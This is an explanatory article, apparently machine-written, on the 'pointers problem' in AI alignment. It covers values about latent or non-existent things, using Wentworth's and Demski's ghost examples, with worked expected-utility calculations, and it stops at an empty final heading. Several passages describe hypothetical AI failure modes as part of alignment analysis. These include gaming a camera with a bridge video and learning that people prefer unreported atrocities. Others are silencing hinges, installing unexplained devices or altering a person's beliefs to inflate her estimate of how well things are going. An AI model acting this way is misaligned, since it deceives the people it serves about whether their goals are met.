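# The pointers problem and values about things that do not exist

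## How a value can depend on something that may not exist

The pointers problem is an open problem in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the field that tries to build AI systems that pursue what people want. People value things such as a friend's happiness or the survival of a forest, but they know these things only through an internal picture of the world, which may be wrong about what exists. The problem is to identify what, if anything, in the real world or in another agent's picture of it corresponds to the things a person values.

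In *The Pointers Problem* (November 2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrated the difficulty with a person who wants ghosts to be happy. Merely believing that ghosts are happy would not satisfy this person. Wentworth asked what an AI that serves this person should do if there are no ghosts.

### World models and latent variables

A world model is an agent's internal picture of what exists and how it behaves. Wentworth treats it as a probability distribution over variables, so the agent assigns a probability to each way things might be. Some variables are observables, whose values the agent gets from its senses or instruments, and the rest are latent variables, which it has to infer. Most of what people talk about is latent. For example, when light strikes the eye, the brain infers a tree. The tree's atoms are latent too, and Wentworth points out that even a perfect reasoner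 could not work out all their positions from a video.

Suppose Ana can observe whether her friend smiles but has to infer whether he is happy, which is latent. She starts out 70% confident that he is happy. She also believes that he smiles at her 90% of the time when he is happy and, out of politeness, 40% of the time when he is not. When he smiles, she compares the probability that he is happy and smiling (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) with the probability that he is unhappy and smiling (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). Her confidence that he is happy rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.12), or 84%. More smiles would raise it further, but never to 100%.

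In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why a mind would contain variables that it can never observe. Suppose five symptoms tend to occur together. A model that links each symptom directly to every other needs ten links, but a model that links each symptom to one hidden variable, "depression", needs only five. The second model is shorter and often quicker to use, and it may predict just as well. Yet Demski notes that many psychologists think depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no single hidden thing behind them. A model can therefore include a variable because it is convenient. A person whose model includes such a variable may then come to care about it, and this is one ordinary way for a value to depend on something that may not exist.

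### Expected utility

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, joins a world model to a utility function: a rule that gives each state of the world a number for how much the agent values it. An agent rarely knows which state its action will bring about. It can, however, take each state that might follow, multiply that state's utility by its probability and add up the results. The total is the expected utility of the action. Wentworth's stand-in for a human being is an agent that picks the action a with the highest value of

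E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X is all the variables in the agent's model taken together, u is the utility function and E is the probability-weighted average. The model takes the form of a causal network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects and never loop back. The expression do(a) means that the agent sets the action itself, so that only the things downstream of the action change.

Suppose Ana's utility is 1 if her friend is happy and 0 if he is not. She could pay him to smile. A paid smile is no evidence of his mood, so if the money does not cheer him up, the probability that he is happy stays at 70% and the expected utility of paying is 0.7. She could instead call him for an hour, which she thinks would raise the probability to 80%. The call has the higher expected utility, although only the payment guarantees a smile. Smiles matter to Ana as evidence of his happiness, which is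 the latent variable her utility function takes as input.

Wentworth's agent is simpler than any person. It reasons perfectly within its model and is clearly separated from the world it acts on. He accepts that this ties his definitions to one idealised kind of agent. But it also shows that the problem does not come from flaws in human reasoning, since an agent with none of our biases would have it too.

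### Valuing the truth, and valuing what one never thinks about

E[u(X)] is the agent's estimate of how well things are going by its own standards. But the agent wants u(X) itself to be high, and it may never learn whether it is. Wentworth gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life somewhere, and never finding out. In a later review of the essay, he adds the example of a customer who pays a company to etch some names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If an employee leaves the names off, the customer will probably never know, but they still didn't get what they wanted.

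One commenter on the essay disagreed, arguing that we want our friends to be truly happy because false impressions are eventually exposed, and that we ultimately care about our own later estimate of their happiness. That may partly describe how people feel about their friends, but it does not fit the plaque, where the false impression would never be corrected. Most customers would still refuse if they were offered a discount in advance for leaving the names off, along with a promise that they would forget the arrangement.

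The difference between truth and estimate matters for value learning, the project of building an AI that infers what a person values and acts on it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little news coverage. The person does not notice it in the pictures and ranks that world no lower than a similar one without the genocide. In other worlds, the news has reported the mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. An AI that optimised for the rankings could conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It would have learned what raises the person's estimate, E[u(X)], but not what the person cares about. Wentworth adds that this diagnosis assumes that a true u(X) exists. It is unclear whether one does when a latent variable corresponds to nothing real.

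People also value things that never cross their minds. That seems odd if a utility function is something an agent calculates, because nobody could calculate the happiness of eight billion people before deciding on lunch. Wentworth's explanation borrows a trick from programming called lazy evaluation. A program can represent an infinite list, such as all the even numbers, by storing the rule that generates it and computing an entry only when something asks for that entry. A world model can work in the same way, and so can a utility function. Suppose that an agent's utility is a sum of terms

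u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

with one term for each person's happiness, and that the decision at hand affects only the third person. Every other term is the same whichever option the agent takes, so the agent can compare the options by f(X₃) alone. The happiness of a stranger in Mumbai is one of the terms that drop out. Someone in another country can value that stranger's happiness all their life without once thinking about it, because none of their choices makes a difference to it that they could predict.

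The arrangement saves a great deal of work but leaves most of the model unexamined. A person can value something for years without ever needing to check whether the variable corresponds to anything that exists.

### The two parts of the problem

Ana thinks of her friend's happiness as a fact about him that she can get right or wrong, not as a variable in a model. This is why Wentworth uses the term "pointers". In programming, a pointer is the stored address of data held elsewhere. To the person whose model contains it, a latent variable similarly seems to refer to something real. That real thing, if it exists, is the variable's referent.

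The pointers problem then has two parts:

- whether a given latent variable corresponds to anything in the world, or in another agent's world model, at all
- if it does, what it corresponds to

"Tree" passes the first test easily. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells an observer something about the others. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model would pick out the pattern. "Ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably fail the test, although people can easily think about both.

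The second part can be hard even when the first is easy. Ana's single variable for her friend's happiness might correspond to a complicated function of thousands of quantities in a far more detailed model of his brain. Wentworth also asks what "correspond" should mean, and how to turn the answer into an objective that an AI could use. Without that, he argues, the phrase "an AI that learns human values" has no definite meaning. He compares this to expecting a program to learn to imitate grep, a tool for searching text, without access to any text.

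He took the name from earlier posts by Demski. The first, *Stable Pointers to Value: An Agent Embedded in Its Own Utility Function* (2017), is cited in MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, a long treatment of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In the second, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski asks how one could robustly point an AI at what people want, using bridge-building as an example. If the AI judges success by its camera images, it can score well by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. Demski therefore considers an AI that first learns a model of the world and then learns to recognise bridge-building as a state of that model. This AI has no incentive to play videos, but it may learn the wrong category. People labelled its training examples, so "situations that people labelled as bridge-building" fits those examples at least as well as bridge-building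 does.

Demski's "pointer" is something designers use to direct an AI at human values, while Wentworth's is a variable in a person's head that seems to refer to the world. Wentworth thought they were both describing the same problem but said he was not certain. In his 2021 post, Demski split the subject into several problems that people had been conflating, including the limits on how well people can evaluate options and the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour. He judged that Wentworth's essay mainly describes what he calls the ontology mismatch problem.

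### Two models, neither of them adequate

An ontology is the set of kinds of things in a world model. A medieval farmer's ontology might include saints and humours, while a chemist's includes molecules. An AI that learns mainly by predicting its data may develop an ontology unlike that of the person it is supposed to help. Its designers then have to decide whether it should compute expected utility using its own model or the person's.

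The person's model is one candidate. The utility function makes sense there because the model contains every variable the function uses. But the model may predict badly, and an AI that plans with bad predictions will get bad results by anyone's standards. The model may even leave out some of the AI's possible actions. Wentworth mentions genetic engineering, which premodern people might have had no way to represent.

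The AI's own model predicts better, but it may lack the variables that the person cares about. For example, a person's utility function might take the mood of ghosts as an input. To compute E[u(X) | do(a)], the AI needs to know that mood, or at least a probability for each possible mood, and a model with no variable for ghosts provides neither. The expected utility is then undefined, like the height of the tallest unicorn. This differs from a utility of zero, which would mean that the action is neither good nor bad. Wentworth calls this position "rock and a hard place".

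Demski gives depression as an example of the same problem. In the example, an AI understands all the interacting symptoms but has no variable that groups them, and people want to be rid of depression but cannot understand the AI's more detailed account. The AI could aim to convince them that depression is gone or fall back on their cruder model, but they want neither, because the first would be a fraud and the second would waste its better understanding.

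A single agent can also face this problem on its own. When it learns more and replaces its world model with a better one, the new model may not contain the things its values refer to. This is called an ontological crisis, and Peter de Blanc analysed it before Wentworth wrote about the pointers problem. In the pointers problem, the old model belongs to the person and the new one to the AI.

### Three people who believe in ghosts

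The ghost example caused some confusion among Wentworth's readers, partly because "a person who wants ghosts to be happy" fits several quite different people.

The first case is a person who believes in ghosts but would change their mind given enough evidence. They are 90% sure that ghosts exist, or odds of nine to one. They then find evidence that is ten times as likely in a world without ghosts as in a world with them. The odds fall to 0.9 to one, and their confidence falls to about 47%. Two more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would bring it below 1%. The person's prior, meaning their starting probabilities and how they would change their mind, already covers a world without ghosts.

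A second person is completely certain of their view. In the mathematics of belief revision, no evidence can change a probability of exactly 100%, so nothing an AI could find or show would change this person's mind. They experience no crisis because their model never changes, but it will always differ from the AI's.

Of the three people, the third is the one who faces an ontological crisis in the full sense, because so much else they value depends on the ghosts. Demski imagines someone who, like nearly everyone they know, tries to make the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and who uses this aim to explain why honesty and diligence matter and why killing relatives is wrong. This person may be quite open to evidence, but if they learned that there were no ghosts, they would not know what to do with themselves. They might keep their values and drop the explanation, drop every value that the ghosts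 had supported, or try to sort out which values the belief had distorted and which they would have held anyway. Demski's point is that the person, looking ahead, would not trust their own first reaction to be the right one. Someone could predict exactly how this person would respond to the news and still not know how they should respond by their own standards.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested that an AI could still help someone who wants ghosts to be happy by acting in whatever way would please ghosts if they existed. At worst, the commenter added, the AI would have to rely solely on the person's extrapolated beliefs about what ghosts are like, meaning what the person would believe after learning more and reasoning better.

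## The view that ghosts pose no special problem

Some of Wentworth's and Demski's readers thought the ghost example was not a problem. They gave different reasons: that the wish requires nothing if there are no ghosts, that an AI trying to please non-existent ghosts would only be sharing a human mistake, and that most of what people value has nothing to do with ghosts. In his version of *The Pointers Problem*, Demski grants that if there are no ghosts, nobody has to worry about whether they are happy or sad. He thinks the difficulty begins when a person's other values depend on the ghosts.

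### A wish with a condition

One commenter on Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* saw no crisis. The commenter wanted ghosts to be happy if they exist, and pointed out that even someone who thinks there are none can want this. Many ordinary wishes work the same way. A passer-by who is almost sure that a crashed car is empty still wants anyone inside to be unhurt, and loses nothing if the car turns out to be empty. On this view, Wentworth's question about what the AI should do if there are no ghosts is easy to answer, because the AI would not need to do anything.

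Whether the answer works depends on what exactly the person wants. "I want ghosts to be happy" could mean any of these:

- **Every ghost is happy.** In logic, a statement about every member of an empty group is true, since the group contains no counterexample. If there are no ghosts, this wish comes true automatically.
- **If there are ghosts, they are happy.** The person wants happiness for ghosts on the condition that there are some. If there are none, the wish makes no demand.
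- **There are happy ghosts.** If there are no ghosts, this is false and the wish goes unsatisfied.

The first two are easy to confuse because, in standard logic, "every ghost is happy" and "if there are ghosts, they are all happy" are true in exactly the same circumstances. They differ only if the condition applies to the wanting itself rather than to what the person wants.

The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley defend the idea of such a desire in their article "Desires" (2008). They argue that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition. If the condition fails, the desire is "cancelled", like a bet that is called off, and is neither satisfied nor frustrated. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about the article, gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. Santa does not exist, but it would be odd to conclude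 that the child's desire has been frustrated.

The usual view of desire, which Shaw (2019) describes in *Desire and Satisfaction*, rules out this third outcome. On this view, a desire that something be the case is satisfied if it is the case and frustrated otherwise, so the wish about ghosts must either come true automatically or fail.

Shaw also argues that McDaniel and Bradley's main evidence does not require a third outcome. In one of their cases, Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. It seems wrong to say that eating satisfied his earlier desire, or that going to bed without eating would have frustrated it. Shaw explains this by saying that "satisfied" has more than one meaning. Tom did eat, as he had wanted to, but his hunger did not end in the normal way, through eating. This explanation works because Tom stopped wanting to eat. It is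 doubtful that it also covers Santa or ghosts, because a child can go on wanting Santa to have a nice Christmas all through Christmas Day.

It is harder to tell which wish a given person has. *Desires with Presuppositions* suggests asking whether going without the object would be bad from that person's point of view. Someone who wants tea with sugar and finds that there is no sugar is disappointed, which suggests that they wanted both. Someone who planned to have an ice cream later if they still felt like it, and then doesn't feel like it, has lost nothing. By this test, the commenter's wish about ghosts is conditional. But a widow who wants her husband's ghost to be happy might feel that she had lost him a second time if she learned that there are no ghosts, because she wanted him to be somewhere as well as to be happy there.

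Other people may never have considered the possibility that there are no ghosts. *theorizing about desire* (2008), from the same blog, discusses the philosopher Liz Harman's suggestion that many desires that look conditional are really unconditional ones that the person did not think through. A child who wants to be a fireman may simply assume that he will still want this as an adult. The post argues for the conditional reading because it explains why he is no worse off if he changes his mind and becomes something else. That is a good reason when the person is clearly no worse off, but this may not be clear for someone who has always believed in ghosts.

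### Why "cancelled" is hard to turn into a number

An AI that maximises expected utility has to give each state of the world a number, so it can't mark a state "cancelled" instead. The table below gives the utility of each state under each wish, with 1 as the best outcome and 0 as the worst.

| What the person wants | No ghosts | Happy ghosts | Unhappy ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ghost is happy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
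| Happiness for ghosts, if there are any | ? | 1 | 0 |
| There are happy ghosts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If nothing the AI can do affects whether ghosts exist, the question mark doesn't affect its choice. Suppose there are no ghosts. Every option then leads to a world without them, so whatever number belongs in that column is the same for every option and drops out of the comparison, as the stranger in Mumbai did. The same is true of the other two rows. Even the widow's wish, which remains unsatisfied, gives the AI no reason to choose one option over another. An AI that is unsure whether ghosts exist would have to weigh the wish by the probability that they do, but the conditional reading handles the simple case well.

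The number matters once the AI can change whether ghosts exist. If the question mark becomes 1, the conditional wish becomes a wish that every ghost be happy, which an AI could satisfy equally well by getting rid of unhappy ghosts or by cheering them up. If the question mark becomes anything less than 1, a world with happy ghosts is better than a world with none, so a sufficiently powerful AI has a reason to try to create some.

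*Desires with Presuppositions* considers counting satisfied desires as good, thwarted ones as bad and cancelled ones as neither, which seems the natural choice. That puts the question mark between 0 and 1. In the comments, the post's author suggests that having a conditional desire might imply that one would rather see it satisfied than cancelled. The comparison with betting supports this. If bets are refunded when rain cancels a match, a gambler who expects to win still has a reason to hope for dry weather, and would have a reason to stop the rain if he could.

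The commenter who wanted ghosts to be happy "if ghosts exist" surely did not mean that anyone should create them. One way to respect this is to use the wish only to compare worlds that contain ghosts, not to decide whether ghosts should exist. People rarely have to spell this out because they cannot make ghosts. A very capable AI might be able to make something that counts as one, especially if its designers left the meaning of "ghost" vague.

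### How much an AI might waste

Another commenter on Wentworth's essay accepted that people have values about things that do not exist, but saw no danger in it. The commenter expected people and their AIs to waste some time and energy on these things, but argued that an AI that pursues the same non-existent things as the people it serves is still aligned with them and will do no more damage than they would.

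The argument has some force. Alignment is usually about whether an AI pursues what people want, and few people think that someone who lights incense for ghosts is dangerous. But people have little to spend on ghosts, and an AI might not be limited in the same way.

Suppose Ben has $2,000 a month. He spends c dollars on ordinary needs and g dollars on incense for ghosts, and his utility is

u = 1,980 × ln(c) + g

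The logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra dollar spent on ordinary needs helps less than the one before. Once c reaches $1,980, another dollar there adds no more utility than a dollar of incense. Ben therefore spends $1,980 on ordinary needs and $20, or 1% of his budget, on incense. If an AI with the same utility function managed $1 million a month for him, it would also stop at $1,980 for ordinary needs and spend the remaining $998,020 on incense. The share going to ghosts would rise from 1% to 99.8%, although the values would not have changed.

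The result depends on the assumption that the value of incense never levels off. If Ben's utility were instead

u = 99 × ln(c) + ln(g)

he would spend 1% of any budget on incense, and the AI would spend $10,000 out of its million. Both functions predict that Ben spends $20 out of $2,000, so an AI that had only seen him on his usual income could not tell which was right. The waste might be tiny or it might be nearly everything.

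The commenter could reply that Ben would do the same with a million dollars, so the AI is no worse than he is. One of Demski's readers answered a similar argument about inconsistent values by pointing out that an AI whose flaws are no worse than a human's can still do more harm than a human if it is much more capable. Also, Ben buys incense because he thinks ghosts will enjoy it, while an AI that knows there are no ghosts would buy it knowing that nobody will. Ben wants ghosts to actually be happy, so the purchase achieves nothing by his own standards, and he would presumably want the AI to tell him so.

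This argument also conflicts with the conditional reading. It implies that the AI should copy Ben's mistake and buy some incense, whereas the conditional reading implies that the AI should buy none if there are no ghosts. Readers can therefore agree that ghosts pose no special problem and still disagree about what the AI should do.

### How many values depend on ghosts

A reader of Demski's post argued that losing a belief in ghosts would not change most of a person's values. The reader thinks of human values as a collection of "shards", each of which makes certain decisions more or less likely. Only a few shards take ghosts as an input. When a person learns that ghosts are not real, those few stop affecting decisions, but the others, such as the one that leads the person to protect their family, still do. The reader accepted that one could contrive a mind in which most values depended on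 something unreal, but did not find this worrying.

In Wentworth's model, the term for ghosts would stop affecting the person's decisions, and the terms for family, friends and honesty would stay the same. This is probably close to what would happen for many people who half-believe in ghosts.

Even then, just deleting the ghost term may not be right. Another reader of the same post discussed people who light incense for ghosts. If there are no ghosts, something else must explain why they do it. They may want to do what others around them do, or they may like incense. Some of these explanations look a little like values, and an AI that stopped lighting the incense might take away something people cared about.

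The commenter who was relaxed about waste also distinguished concepts that a person ties to patterns in what they perceive from concepts with no such connection, and thought that the connected ones usually keep the others in check. But the commenter also thought that if enough unconnected concepts accumulate, they can support one another and crowd out the rest. More than a few values are then affected.

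### Demski's reply

Demski replies in steps, conceding something to the deflationary view at every step but the last. He begins with a person whose only wish is for ghosts to be happy, and grants that this wish poses no problem if ghosts don't exist.

He then considers a person whose honesty, diligence and family duties depend on the ghosts of their ancestors. Learning that there are no ghosts would be a serious matter for this person. The example is realistic, since ancestor veneration is common.

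But Demski allows that even this might not be a problem for an AI. The person may talk about ghosts when explaining their values to strangers, yet still be able to think about a world without them. If the person's beliefs include how they would respond to learning that ghosts don't exist, an AI that understood them well enough could work out that response and act on it.

So his final condition is that the person does not trust that response. They would want to think carefully about what good reasoning looks like in a world without ghosts before anyone treated their reaction as revealing what they really value.

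Demski's post lists three ways the person could then respond. They could keep the values without the explanation, revise only the values that the belief had distorted, or drop everything that the ghosts had supported. The last option might leave them with physical pleasure, beauty and non-ceremonial dancing. In a discussion under Wentworth's essay, Demski had also suggested that the person could keep the values along with a more abstract idea of making the ancestors happy. This idea does not require the ancestors to be around. For instance, the person might try to live as their grandparents would have wished.

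These responses would lead an AI to act differently. Suppose it manages the family's property and receives a good offer for land that the ancestors are supposed to watch over. If the person keeps all their values, or keeps the abstract idea of pleasing the ancestors, the AI should probably refuse. If they give up everything that the ancestors had justified, it should probably sell. If they want to revise only the distorted values, it first has to find out whether the wish to keep the land is one of them.

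The argument about shards does not establish which of these responses is right. Its prediction that the person will go on protecting their family may be correct, since the habit might never have depended on their beliefs about ghosts. But Demski's person already accepts that their reaction is predictable, and doubts whether it would be the right one. To show that ghosts pose no problem for this person, one would have to show that the person would approve of the reaction after thinking it over. Demski proposes that the AI should learn how the person thinks such changes of mind ought to go.

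### Which believers the view covers

The deflationary view works best for the person who is 90% sure that ghosts exist but would change their mind given enough evidence. If this person's wish applies only if ghosts exist, and the AI does not treat it as a reason to create them, there is nothing left to explain, because the person already has a view about what to do in a world without ghosts and the AI can act on it. The deflationary view works less well for someone like the widow, who wants there to be happy ghosts. The AI still need not do anything for ghosts that do not exist, but it cannot truthfully tell her that she has lost nothing.

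If a person is completely certain that ghosts exist, the conditional reading does not settle what the AI should do, because it leaves open whose beliefs determine whether the condition holds. The ghosts need attention if the person's beliefs determine this, but not if the AI's do. Demski doubts that many people hold their beliefs so rigidly, and he did not think the ghost example was mainly about such people.

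The view does not resolve the case of a person whose values rest on belief in their ancestors' ghosts. It implies that the AI should stop trying to please the ghosts, but it does not settle what the AI should do about the honesty, diligence and family duties that the belief supported.

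## The view that the AI should act on the person's extrapolated beliefs about ghosts

The commenter who suggested relying on a person's extrapolated beliefs made three separate claims in a few sentences:

- The AI should do what would make ghosts happy if they were real.
- In the worst case, the person's "coherent extrapolated" beliefs are the AI's only source of information about how ghosts work.
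- Any proper general solution to the pointers problem will cover this case.

The commenter added that each state of an agent apparently corresponds to a probability distribution over worlds. This suggests how an AI could learn about ghosts that do not exist. Some of the worlds that a believer thinks possible contain ghosts with moods and preferences. An AI can learn about these ghosts by studying the believer, just as an atheist who studies religion can learn what worshippers expect a sacrifice to achieve.

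The proposal therefore works even if "ghost" has no referent. The AI's question is about the person, who certainly exists.

### From extrapolated wishes to extrapolated beliefs

The phrase "coherent extrapolated" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes a goal for an extremely powerful AI. In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew the diamond was there. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

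Fred's case requires only one extra fact. In Yudkowsky's full proposal, the AI would estimate what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had grown up further together. It would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. He imagines the AI using a detailed model of each person's mind to estimate what would happen if that person gained new knowledge, thought for a year or grew up for another fifty years. He wants there to be a fact about what people would wish for, so that the AI can estimate it like any other fact.

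The commenter applies this idea to one person's beliefs, so "coherent" no longer refers to agreement among many people and presumably means that the person's beliefs are consistent with one another. Someone who believes both that ghosts can pass through any wall and that a locked door keeps them out would have to give up one of these beliefs.

The AI also treats the person's beliefs differently in the two cases. Fred's mistaken belief about the boxes would keep him from getting the diamond, so the AI uses its own knowledge instead. In the commenter's proposal, the AI has no better knowledge of what pleases ghosts, so it relies on the person's belief.

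But this is true of only some beliefs about ghosts. An AI may know a lot that is relevant to whether ghosts exist, such as why the stairs creak at night and how grief affects what people see. Arbital's later article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the extrapolated person as knowing everything the AI knows. If the AI is almost certain that ghosts don't exist, and its reasons would convince the person, the extrapolated person will be almost certain too.

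The AI can add much less about what ghosts would be like, because it has no ghosts to study. It might still know something relevant. Suppose Carla's only reason for thinking that ghosts enjoy incense is that her grandmother said so, and the AI knows from old letters that her grandmother got the idea from an incense seller. If Carla learned this, she might become less confident that ghosts enjoy incense without changing her mind about whether ghosts exist.

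### The incense calculation

Extrapolating Carla's beliefs therefore gives the AI both p, the probability that ghosts exist, and her conditional ghost beliefs, which are about what ghosts would be like and would want if they existed. People can have such conditional beliefs about things they don't believe in. An adult who no longer believes in Santa can still say whether Santa would prefer a mince pie or a brick.

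If nothing the AI does affects whether ghosts exist, the expected utility of an action a is

E[u | do(a)] = p × E[u | ghosts, do(a)] + (1 − p) × E[u | no ghosts, do(a)]

The conditional ghost beliefs determine the first expectation on the right, and p determines how much it counts.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that happy ghosts are worth 100 units of utility to Carla and that unhappy ghosts, or no ghosts, are worth 0. If ghosts exist, she thinks that burning incense makes them happy with probability 0.8 and that doing nothing leaves them happy with probability 0.3. Incense costs 1 unit whether or not there are ghosts. Burning it has an expected utility of 80p − 1, doing nothing has an expected utility of 30p, and the net gain from incense is

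50p − 1

Carla is 90% sure that ghosts exist. Suppose her extrapolated probability, the one she would have if she knew what the AI knows, is 0.001. The AI could set p to either number, or it could assume that ghosts are real and set p to 1.

| What the AI uses | p | Net gain from incense | Most it would pay for incense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's present belief | 0.9 | 44 | 45 |
| Carla's extrapolated belief | 0.001 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
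| The supposition that ghosts are real | 1 | 49 | 50 |

These are three different policies. The AI burns the incense if it uses Carla's present belief or supposes that ghosts are real, but not if it uses her extrapolated belief. If the incense cost 47 units, the AI would burn it only if it supposed that ghosts are real.

The commenter did not specify which policy they had in mind. "Do what would make ghosts happy if they were real" sounds like setting p to 1, while "coherent extrapolated beliefs" suggests setting it to 0.001. An AI could combine the two by using the extrapolated conditional beliefs but not the extrapolated p.

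However, suppose Dan shares Carla's wish and her idea of what ghosts would enjoy, but thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that they exist. An AI that ignored p and assumed ghosts were real would spend as much on them for Dan as for Carla, and Dan would reasonably ask why his money was going to something he does not believe in. If he also wanted any dragons that exist to be well fed, the AI would have to give that wish full weight too, along with every other wish about things that probably do not exist.

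An AI that uses each person's present belief would treat Carla and Dan differently, as it should. But it would act on a belief that Carla would give up if she knew what the AI knows, which is like handing Fred box A. If the point of extrapolation is to avoid that mistake, the AI should use the extrapolated p.

A drawback is that the AI would then refuse to do something Carla currently wants. Yudkowsky thinks people are bad at extrapolating a friend's volition and too inclined to interfere, so they should not extrapolate it beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He thinks a powerful AI calls for different precautions, and that obediently granting a dangerous wish is not kind. But incense is hardly dangerous, so even if the AI's calculation comes out at −0.95, it could tell Carla what it thinks and let her decide, much as one could open both boxes and let Fred look inside.

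### When pleasing ghosts costs nothing

If incense were free, the net gain would be 50p, which is positive for any p above zero. The AI would therefore make the offering even if it thought ghosts extremely unlikely, and would be indifferent only if p were exactly zero. Similarly, if two dates for a family dinner suited everyone equally well and Carla thought that ghosts would prefer one of them, the AI should pick that one.

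The same reasoning applies when the AI has already decided to make an offering and is choosing between two that cost the same. The offering more likely to please ghosts if they exist is better at any p above zero, so the AI can choose correctly by assuming that ghosts are real. The value of p matters only when pleasing ghosts competes with another goal.

This supports the commenter's view that the AI need not simply do nothing, though it might do very little. At an extrapolated p of 0.001, an offering is worth at most 0.05 units, so a few minutes of anyone's time or a slight risk of fire could outweigh it.

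A low p does not always mean low spending, though. Suppose Carla cares about 10,000 ghosts, that making each one happy is worth 100 units, and that one stick of incense serves them all. The net gain at the same p of 0.001 is then

50 × 10,000 × 0.001 − 1 = 499

Whether this answer is right depends on whether her concern grows in proportion to the number of ghosts. If it does, an AI that multiplies probabilities by utilities could spend a lot of her money on beings that she would almost certainly agree do not exist.

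Yudkowsky suggested a possible safeguard, although he was still revising his rules as he wrote. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and "spread" for how unpredictable the extrapolation is. As either increases, it should weaken the case for doing something much faster than it weakens a warning not to do it. An AI that followed a similar rule for beliefs would be reluctant to build a temple for ghosts based on an extrapolation that Carla could not follow, but more willing to leave an old tree standing based on one.

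### How evidence changes the ghosts

The calculation made the simplifying assumption that Carla's conditional beliefs stayed fixed while p fell from 0.9 to 0.001. Evidence against ghosts usually counts more heavily against some kinds of ghosts than others, so it would also change her beliefs about what ghosts would be like if they existed.

Suppose Carla thinks that if ghosts exist, there is a 90% chance they are sociable and a 10% chance they are shy. Incense makes sociable ghosts happy with probability 0.88. Shy ghosts dislike smoke and are happy around incense with probability 0.08. The weighted average is the 0.8 used above. Without incense, either kind is happy with probability 0.3.

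The AI now films the house for a year and records nothing unusual. Carla agrees that sociable ghosts would have had only a 1% chance of staying out of sight for so long, while shy ghosts would have had a 90% chance. The two possibilities now have weights of

0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for sociable ghosts

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for shy ghosts

If there are any ghosts in the house, they are therefore 91% likely to be shy. Incense would make them happy with a probability of only 0.15, half what it would be if the AI did nothing. If a house without ghosts was certain to produce an uneventful film, Carla's p falls from 0.9 to about 0.47. That would have been more than enough to justify burning incense, but incense is now a bad idea even if it is free.

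An offering with no downside is therefore worth making at any p above zero only if the extrapolated person still expects ghosts to like it. The AI cannot extrapolate p and then combine it with Carla's original idea of ghosts, because the film affects both. As evidence accumulates, the ghosts that remain possible are those that would have escaped notice, and they may be very different from the ones she wanted to please. There may also be no fact about what such ghosts would enjoy.

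### How an AI without ghosts in its model can do the calculation

An AI with no variable for ghosts has to calculate expected utility with the person's model, although that model may make poor predictions. Wentworth adds in *The Pointers Problem* that people lack the processing power to work out all the effects of an AI's actions.

Wentworth's reply to another reader of the essay contains an identity that helps to divide up the work. It separates the variables in the person's model into observations o, actions a and latent variables. It then defines a new utility function that takes only observations and actions as inputs:

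u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, a]

This is the person's estimate of how well things are going, given that they have observed o and know that the action was a. The latent variables have not disappeared from the person's thinking, but the estimate averages over all the values they might have. The expected utility of an action is then the average of u′ over the possible observations:

E[u(X) | do(a)] = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u′(o, a)

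where Σ means adding up the results for every possible o. An agent that maximises u′ makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises u. Wentworth's purpose was to show that behaviour alone cannot reveal which of the two an agent cares about.

Suppose that Carla listens to her house at night. To keep the numbers simple, take only her beliefs on the supposition that ghosts exist. She thinks that the ghosts are happy with probability 0.5 if the house is quiet and 0.1 if it creaks, and that quiet and creaking nights are equally likely. On average, the ghosts are happy with probability

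0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3

which matches her estimate for doing nothing.

The AI can now take u′ from Carla and predict the noise itself. It needs to know about timber, humidity and hinges, and what she would conclude from a quiet night, but it does not need a variable for ghosts. This goes beyond Wentworth's identity, which uses the same model for both parts of the calculation, but it lets the AI use its own knowledge of everything Carla can observe.

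#### Oiling the hinges

The method is dangerous if the AI ignores its own part in producing the observation. Suppose that the creaking comes from the hinges and that oiling them would guarantee a quiet night. An AI that considers only what Carla would conclude from a quiet house would expect the probability that the ghosts are happy to rise from 0.3 to 0.5. If happy ghosts are worth 100 units, a can of oil appears to be worth 20, even though it does nothing for the ghosts.

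An AI that correctly uses u′(o, a) asks what Carla would conclude if she heard nothing and also knew that it had oiled the hinges. She would say that the oil explains the silence. The probability would stay at 0.3, so the AI would gain nothing, just as Ana gains nothing by paying her friend to smile.

This only works if Carla understands the action. Suppose the AI silences the house with loudspeakers that cancel out sound. If she knew only that the AI had put some boxes in the hall, she might still take the silence as a sign that the ghosts are happy. The AI therefore has to include the effects of its own actions in what the extrapolated Carla knows. Otherwise, it would have a reason to prefer methods she does not understand.

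The AI could also try to change Carla's beliefs. If it persuaded her that ghosts are always happy in houses with a broadband connection, and then recalculated u′ from her new beliefs, it could make the ghosts seem much happier by installing a router. The AI can avoid this by extrapolating from Carla as she was before it tried to influence her. Yudkowsky's version of extrapolation allows for this, because the AI works with a model of the person's mind and does not need to change the person.

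#### When the AI and the person expect different noises

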